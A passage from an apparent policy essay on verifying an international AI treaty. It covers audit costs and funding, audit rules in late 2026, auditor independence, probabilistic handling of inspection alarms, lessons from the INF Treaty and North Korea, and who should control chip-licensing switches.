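| Destroying 300 chips to look for tampering | $9 million |
| Destroying 3,000 chips | $90 million |

A full AAL-4 audit could therefore cost tens of millions of dollars per company, and more than $100 million if inspectors wanted to detect tampering with one chip in a thousand. Auditing a few AI companies to treaty standard could cost as much as the IAEA's entire inspection programme, which applies safeguards in some 190 countries. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff, of whom roughly 300 are inspectors. It planned an operational regular budget of €435.8 million for 2025. Well over a third of that budget usually goes to inspection and related checks, and the rest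 pays for the agency's other regular work, from cancer treatment to nuclear safety.

A company that spends $10 billion on AI development over three years could afford an audit costing $100 million a year, which would come to 3 per cent of that spending. The harder problem is to collect the money without letting the payer influence the result. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay AAL-3 and AAL-4 auditors. They list possible sources, including insurers, funds run by a regulator, levies on the industry and payments from business customers, and recommend more research before anyone chooses. Insurers are attractive for domestic audits because they lose money if they misjudge a risk, but they suit a treaty less well because they lose nothing if a rival state gains a military advantage.

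Member states fund the IAEA through compulsory contributions, with a separate portion for safeguards, as the IAEA's assessments for 2026 show. This prevents a power company from cutting its inspectors' pay, but governments can still pay late, which in 2023 caused the worst cash shortage in the agency's history. The agency's 2025 plan also listed €160.8 million of unfunded operational work. The European Union expects the agency's safeguards duties to need more money, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*.

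An AI inspectorate would be especially vulnerable if the United States and China provided most of its money. A levy on advanced chips would be harder to withhold than a yearly contribution if chipmakers paid it directly to the inspectorate. A 0.1 per cent levy would raise $120 million from $120 billion of sales. The inspectorate could also keep a year's costs in reserve, so that a government could not stop an inspection by delaying a payment.

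### Audit pledges and laws in December 2026

No pledge or law in force provides for audits by a foreign government, and several leave the company to choose its own auditor.

President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Earlier that month, Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The accord at first had no deadlines, but in December Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Under the timetable, each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls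 and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the deadline just by signing a contract. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that agreed on the dates. That might help auditors get access to secret information, but it would do little to reassure China.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go much further. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later training. Developers with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would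 need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety framework.

The largest developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. It would judge whether the framework was good enough, including for models that only staff use, and would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend work on the model.

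These are strong powers for a domestic audit. The government could also order extra assessments to check earlier findings, much as the engineers repeated readings in Gujarat. But the company would still choose its auditor. The bill forbids yearly compliance auditors to accept payment that depends on their findings, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

A foreign government would also notice that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the US government, which could include military use, and that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Better algorithms may make smaller models dangerous, so a treaty would need to let officials lower the threshold but not raise it.

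Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

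California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to undergo an outside audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and the Illinois version adds an annual audit.

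The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission more direct powers. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model and its source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks companies to get independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, but Brundage and colleagues noted in January that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed it.

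| | Status | Who examines the company | Main shortfall for a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White House accord** | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | An auditor the company hires | No duty to finish or to give a set level of access |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Bill | A licensed organisation the company hires | One government licenses the auditors; excludes risks from lawful US government activity |
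| **California's SB 53** | In force since January 2026 | State officials review what companies report | No required audit |
| **Illinois framework** | Modelled on SB 53 | An outside auditor, once a year | A 90-day hidden run could start and finish between audits |
| **EU AI Act** | Powers to fine since August 2026 | The Commission or its experts | Covers models on the European market, so a secret model used only in California or Beijing could escape it |

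### Capture, box-ticking and scarce expertise

Critics of private auditing can point to a long record of auditors who put their clients' interests first. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and the following year Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Accountants now often treat a client that provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's income as a threat to the firm's independence. This rule would be hard to apply in frontier AI because there are so few companies. An auditor that earned all its income in equal shares from the six companies with December deadlines would get about 17 per cent from each.

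Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that the limit may have to be higher. They would also forbid lead auditors to own shares in the company, make all auditors disclose their financial ties, and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. These rules address financial conflicts of interest better than national loyalty. An American auditor with no shares in an American company may still not want China to learn about the company's violation, and a Chinese auditor may feel the same way about a Chinese company, so inspectors from the other side are still necessary.

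An audit can also become a routine of filling in forms. The old audits in Gujarat had certified teams, a standard report and a yearly deadline, yet nearly a third of the readings were false passes. The problem is worse for AI, which can change within months, while official standards often take years to develop. But if standards are flexible, companies can look for the auditor who interprets them most generously. Brundage and colleagues therefore want fixed goals but changeable methods, with auditors free to choose their own tests and follow unexpected evidence.

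Planted violations can test human auditors as well as AI readers. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the person paying for the monitoring secretly changes something at random to see whether the monitor reports it. With the company's consent, a treaty's supervisors could add a false job to the compute records or hide a harmless undeclared model on a server. If they planted ten violations and a team found them all, they could be 95 per cent confident that the team would find at least 74 per cent of similar ones. Company staff who knew where the violations were might tip off the team, so as few of them as possible should know.

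The FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed organisation from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless it had committed wilful misconduct. This seems too generous, because a careless auditor would risk only its licence. But without any protection, small firms might refuse to audit the most dangerous systems for fear of being sued for far more than they earn. Brundage and colleagues support limited protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as somebody remains liable for the harm.

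The shortage of experts is the hardest of these problems to solve quickly. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluations. Placing three teams of 30 at each of ten companies would take 900 people. The best candidates often already work for the companies or own shares in them. The AI Evaluator Forum's founding members were all in the United States and Britain.

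The proposed remedies are to train academics as part-time auditors, automate more of the work, and let specialists from different organisations work under one lead auditor. Recent company employees could do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit. Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation programme with a basic certificate and further qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. A treaty would require Chinese and American examiners to recognise each other's certificates. The two countries could start by training inspectors together on an openly published model, since neither would have to reveal a secret.

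## Judging uncertain findings and acting on them

Most of what inspectors find will be anomalies, results that don't fit the company's declaration but don't prove a violation. A power meter might show 3 per cent more energy than the declared jobs should have used. The company may have run a secret job, a cooling fan may have failed, or an engineer may have recorded the wrong clock speed. Somebody has to judge how likely each explanation is before one government accuses another of breaking a treaty.

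### What an alarm means

Suppose inspectors check a company every week, and 1 per cent of weeks contain a violation. The check catches 90 per cent of violations and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of weeks without one. Out of 10,000 weeks, 100 contain a violation, and the check raises an alarm in 90 of them. It also raises an alarm in 495 of the other 9,900 weeks. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 per cent, are real.

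A second, independent check with the same error rates makes the findings much more reliable. Both checks would raise an alarm in 81 of the 100 guilty weeks but in only about 25 of the innocent ones, so a double alarm means a violation about 77 per cent of the time. An alarm from a third independent check raises this to 98 per cent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would also help, because a single alarm would then be real almost half the time.

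The result also depends on how common violations are, which nobody knows. A government that thought its rival cheated in 10 per cent of weeks would put the chance of a violation after one alarm at 67 per cent. Two governments could therefore read the same meter, calculate correctly, and disagree about whether the other side had probably cheated. More evidence would bring their estimates closer together, to 77 and 97 per cent after two alarms.

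Combining two checks works only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that in 2 per cent of innocent weeks, a software update changes both power use and network traffic, setting off both alarms. Each check still has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, but a double alarm now means a violation only 28 per cent of the time. Before counting a second alarm as confirmation, inspectors need to ask whether one innocent event could have caused both.

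### Combining six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify a whole agreement.

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in AI chips** | The most detailed view of what a chip did | The maker may be untrustworthy, and repairing a flaw may mean replacing the chips |
| **Network taps** | Engineers can add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
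| **Analogue sensors, such as power meters** | Engineers can add them to existing chips | A wide margin of error |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Simple and nearly ready to use | Depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| **Staff interviews** | Simple, with many precedents | Depend on how well people lie |
| **National intelligence** | Can work without the other side's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

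If each of the six layers caught half of all violations, and the layers failed independently, the chance that all six would miss a given violation would be 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64. Together they would catch about 98 per cent.

More layers also produce more false alarms. If each of the six layers has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, at least one will raise an alarm in 27 per cent of weeks without a violation. The treaty therefore needs a rule for how many alarms should start a serious investigation. The table again assumes that 1 per cent of weeks contain a violation.

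| Alarms needed | Violations caught | Innocent weeks investigated | Share of investigations that find a real violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98% | 27% | 4% |
| Two | 89% | 3.3% | 22% |
| Three | 66% | 0.2% | 75% |

A low threshold makes sense for a cheap step, such as asking a question, and a high one for an accusation.

Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", which seems too generous. The three technical layers all need secure hardware, and none can directly observe chips that inspectors don't know about. To rule out a hidden data centre, they depend on tracking chips from the factory or building locks into them, and neither method covers older chips unless somebody finds them first. The three human layers also share a weakness, because a government could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and much of its rival's spying at once by giving the work to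 a small, closely watched group. Harack and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes to be useful in open settings, such as academic research, but not for secret government projects.

In the worst case, the three technical layers would always fail together, and so would the three human ones. The six layers would then catch only as many violations as two independent layers, 75 per cent instead of 98.

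But some of the dependence helps inspectors. A government that wanted to falsify a chip's reports would need engineers to find a flaw, tamper with the hardware or alter the design, and any of them might talk. Defeating the technical layers therefore makes the human layers more likely to succeed. This advantage will shrink as AI systems take over more of the work. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and a secret project that used AI for most of its engineering could involve far fewer people. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI engineers to report violations too, but admit that a developer could remove that behaviour. But somebody would have to remove it, and that person could become a whistleblower.

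### The steps from an anomaly to a finding

The easiest response to an anomaly is to ask about it. Baker and colleagues cite arms control research that supports a permanent commission of experts from both sides, who can deal with misunderstandings before politicians get involved. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require the accused government to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation.

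If the explanation is poor, inspectors can investigate the same place more closely. In the power meter example, they could rerun more of that week's jobs, install a second meter and interview the technicians on duty. This would be too expensive to do everywhere, and the disruption it causes gives companies a reason to keep accurate records.

Inspectors might then ask for access that the treaty doesn't normally allow. A sealed computer that usually reports only "pass" or "fail" could release a few more details, or a small group of people could read the code. Harack and colleagues suggest that these readers answer each question only with yes or no, and then accept limits on where they work for some years. In an extreme case they might have to live in isolation, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

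A technical body would next decide what the evidence shows, and governments would decide what to do about it. Separating these decisions makes it harder for a government to distort the findings to suit its policy. The IAEA's inspectors report to a governing board of member states, which can refer a case to the United Nations Security Council.

The draft treaty handles this stage less well. Its executive council, which would start with only the United States and China, has to approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so the accused government could veto an inspection of itself. That government must also approve the inspectors. The two countries' own checks would partly make up for this, since the treaty body would give both of them all its data. Each could then reach its own conclusion, but other countries would have to choose which to believe. A better rule would let an inspection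 go ahead automatically once a technical panel had found enough unexplained alarms.

Even a clear violation may leave doubt about who was responsible. A customer may have deceived a cloud company, or a company may have deceived its government. Baker and colleagues propose requiring companies and governments to report any violation they could be expected to notice before foreign inspectors do. A government that stayed silent would then look complicit. That presumption is reasonable, but silence isn't proof, because the government may have missed the violation.

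### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile shows how long these steps can take a government when no technical body can rule on the matter. The treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles began at a range of 500 kilometres, but countries could still test longer-range cruise missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land.

According to Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, Russia used this exception to disguise its tests. It first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each series of tests could pass as legal on its own. Only someone who knew that both used the same missile could conclude that Russia had a mobile, ground-launched weapon with a banned range.

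Coats dated the first tests to the late 2000s. American officials raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014. Russia denied any violation and for years said it did not know which missile the Americans meant. The United States gave Russia details in private but did not publicly use the Russian name for the missile until late 2017. The need to protect intelligence sources made the American case harder for other countries to judge.

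The treaty had a commission for such disputes, which met in 2016 and 2017, but it could not order an inspection or rule against a member. Russia made accusations of its own, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. In July 2018, NATO said only that a Russian violation was the "most plausible assessment". In December, its members jointly declared that Russia had broken the treaty.

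In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers a launcher and a missile container, and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. American officials dismissed the display because nobody can measure a missile's range by looking at its container. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, about six years after it first complained and roughly a decade after the tests began.

An AI company could hide forbidden work by splitting it into pieces that each look legal. To prevent this, an AI treaty would have to let a technical panel combine evidence from different sites and test its conclusion with an inspection. The commission set up under the INF Treaty could do neither without Russia's agreement.

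### North Korea's plutonium

The IAEA had more authority in North Korea and reached a finding much faster. In May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel, all in 1990. Inspectors arrived later that month and took samples at its plant in Yongbyon.

The samples contradicted the declaration. One form of plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium. Chemists remove the americium when they purify plutonium, and it then builds up again, so the amount present shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. Laboratories found signs that plutonium had been separated in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also didn't match the plutonium that North Korea had shown inspectors. North Korea had evidently had more plutonium than it showed them, but the agency could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

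The IAEA asked for explanations, then for access to two sites it suspected of holding undeclared waste. North Korea said they were military sites and refused. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, and the United States showed the agency's board satellite photographs of the sites. Scher and colleagues cite this as a case where a member state's intelligence helped the agency act. In March, North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, the board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with China voting against, and referred the case to the Security Council.

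The technical stage had taken just over ten months, but the political stage was slower and weaker. The Security Council asked North Korea to cooperate and imposed no penalty. In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how much plutonium it could have made. That October, it agreed with the United States to freeze the programme. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

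The agency never found out what was at the two sites. Those drafting an AI treaty should expect companies to obstruct inspectors too, since a company can erase its logs much faster than North Korea could unload a reactor. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation. Inspectors would then need to prove only that a company had refused access or destroyed records, not what it had been hiding.

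### Whether there would be time to respond

Ten months is far too long for many AI violations, since 100,000 chips could finish a large hidden run in about nine days, and a thief could copy a model's weights in minutes. Under the draft treaty's much shorter deadlines, inspectors would arrive on the sixth day if a government used all five days to explain itself, the council approved an inspection at once, and the host opened the site 24 hours later. They might catch a nine-day run before it finished if the complaint came when the run began. During the last 24 hours, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site, but data can leave by cable. The treaty should also require the company to disconnect the site and preserve its logs as soon as the council calls an inspection.

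*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) works out how quickly a country that leads in AI must respond if it has paused development and a rival may be secretly continuing. For a pause that still has a long time to run, the condition is

detection delay + response delay < time the rival needs to catch up

In the paper's model, the rival would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause. Because both sides keep acquiring chips, the time needed to close the same gap falls to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. If detection took three months and the response another six, the leader would be safe at first but not a year later. A procedure as slow as the North Korean one would fail at about the same point, even if the response took no time. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but negotiators should expect to shorten the deadlines every year unless they also limit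 the number of chips.

A country can also leave the treaty openly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a notice period of four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28 per cent had a notice period of four months or less. Four months might be enough warning if the country had to build a data centre first. The notice would be much less useful if the country already had the chips, because it could prepare in secret and start training on the day it left. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI. They estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

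Inspectors gain the most time by completing their checks before anyone can use a new model. Harack and colleagues describe hardware that would encrypt a finished model with two keys, one held by the company and one by the verifier, so that neither could open it alone. The verifier would release its key after the model passed inspection, and could withhold it if something looked wrong. The company would have a strong reason to answer questions quickly, because until then it could not use a model it had spent a lot of money on. But this would work only in known data centres, and only if the hardware resisted tampering.

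### How strong a response to make

Inspectors don't need the same certainty for every response. Let *C* be the harm done by punishing an innocent party, and *H* the harm done by ignoring a real violation. A response does more good than harm, on average, if the probability of a violation is greater than

*C*/(*C* + *H*)

If ignoring a violation would be 20 times as bad as an unnecessary pause, inspectors should ask for a pause whenever the probability of a violation is above 5 per cent, so a single alarm that puts it at 15 per cent is enough. If wrongly imposed sanctions would be as harmful as a missed violation, the threshold is 50 per cent, and governments should wait for a second alarm. If a mistaken military attack would be 20 times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 95 per cent. Three independent alarms would raise the probability above that, but alarms are rarely fully independent,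 and a mistaken attack could start a nuclear war.

Baker and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases, inspectors could demand that a company switch off some or all of its chips while they investigate. At $2 an hour per chip, a week's pause at a site with 100,000 chips would cost about $34 million. Weekly checks at ten such sites would produce about 26 false alarms a year, so pausing after each would waste roughly $870 million. Waiting for two independent alarms would reduce the waste to about $43 million, but would catch 81 per cent of violations instead of 90. A pause also wouldn't affect chips that inspectors haven't found.

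Other countries could stop selling chips or chipmaking equipment to a country that violates the treaty. This would limit what it could do in later years, but it could still use the chips it already has. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes an "enforcement breaking point", the amount of computing below which a policy no longer works. As dangerous models need less computing, more countries and companies can build them with the chips they have, so a threat to cut off supplies becomes weaker.

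**Matching withdrawal.** If one side breaks a limit, the other can stop observing it too. In arms control, this can restore the balance between them. It suits an AI treaty less well if the treaty aims to stop anyone from building a system that nobody can control, because a second country would then be building such a system. Matching a smaller violation, such as delivering data late, is safer and easier to reverse.

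Small violations need some response, because a cheat might commit many and keep each one ambiguous. If ten independent alarms each have a 15 per cent chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is about 80 per cent. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for such cases, including extra inspections.

Whenever time allows, an inspection should come before any response that a government can't reverse, because a false accusation can do lasting damage. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, American inspectors visited in May 1999 and found empty tunnels, which settled the immediate question. If the United States had bombed the site instead, it would have risked a war over a plant that wasn't there.

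### Who controls the switch

Engineers could build the response into the hardware through a licensing scheme, in which an AI chip would slow down or stop unless it regularly received a signed permission. Inspectors could then halt a suspected violation within hours, even at a site they had never found, if its chips had the feature and nobody had disabled it.

But whoever issued the licences could also shut down a rival's AI systems during a trade dispute or a war. Harack and colleagues compare three arrangements. If the inspected country issues its own licences while the verifier watches, it can leave the treaty and keep all its chips running. If the verifier issues them, a country that leaves could lose the use of its chips, but no great power is likely to give a rival that much control over its economy and armed forces. Several parties could instead hold separate keys and issue licences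 together.

Shared keys don't fully solve the problem when there are only two main parties. Suppose the United States and China hold two keys each, and a neutral country holds one. If a licence needs four keys, either government can shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign. If it needs three, the neutral country decides any dispute, because it can side with either government. Every place that stores a key also becomes a target. If a licence needed all five keys, destroying one would eventually stop every chip in the scheme.

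A first agreement should probably avoid giving anyone a remote off switch for chips. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the inspected country issues the licences from a known set of its own chips, and the verifier can see each licence but can't block it. The verifier would learn that a large group of chips was running without an explanation, but would still have to persuade the other government to stop them.
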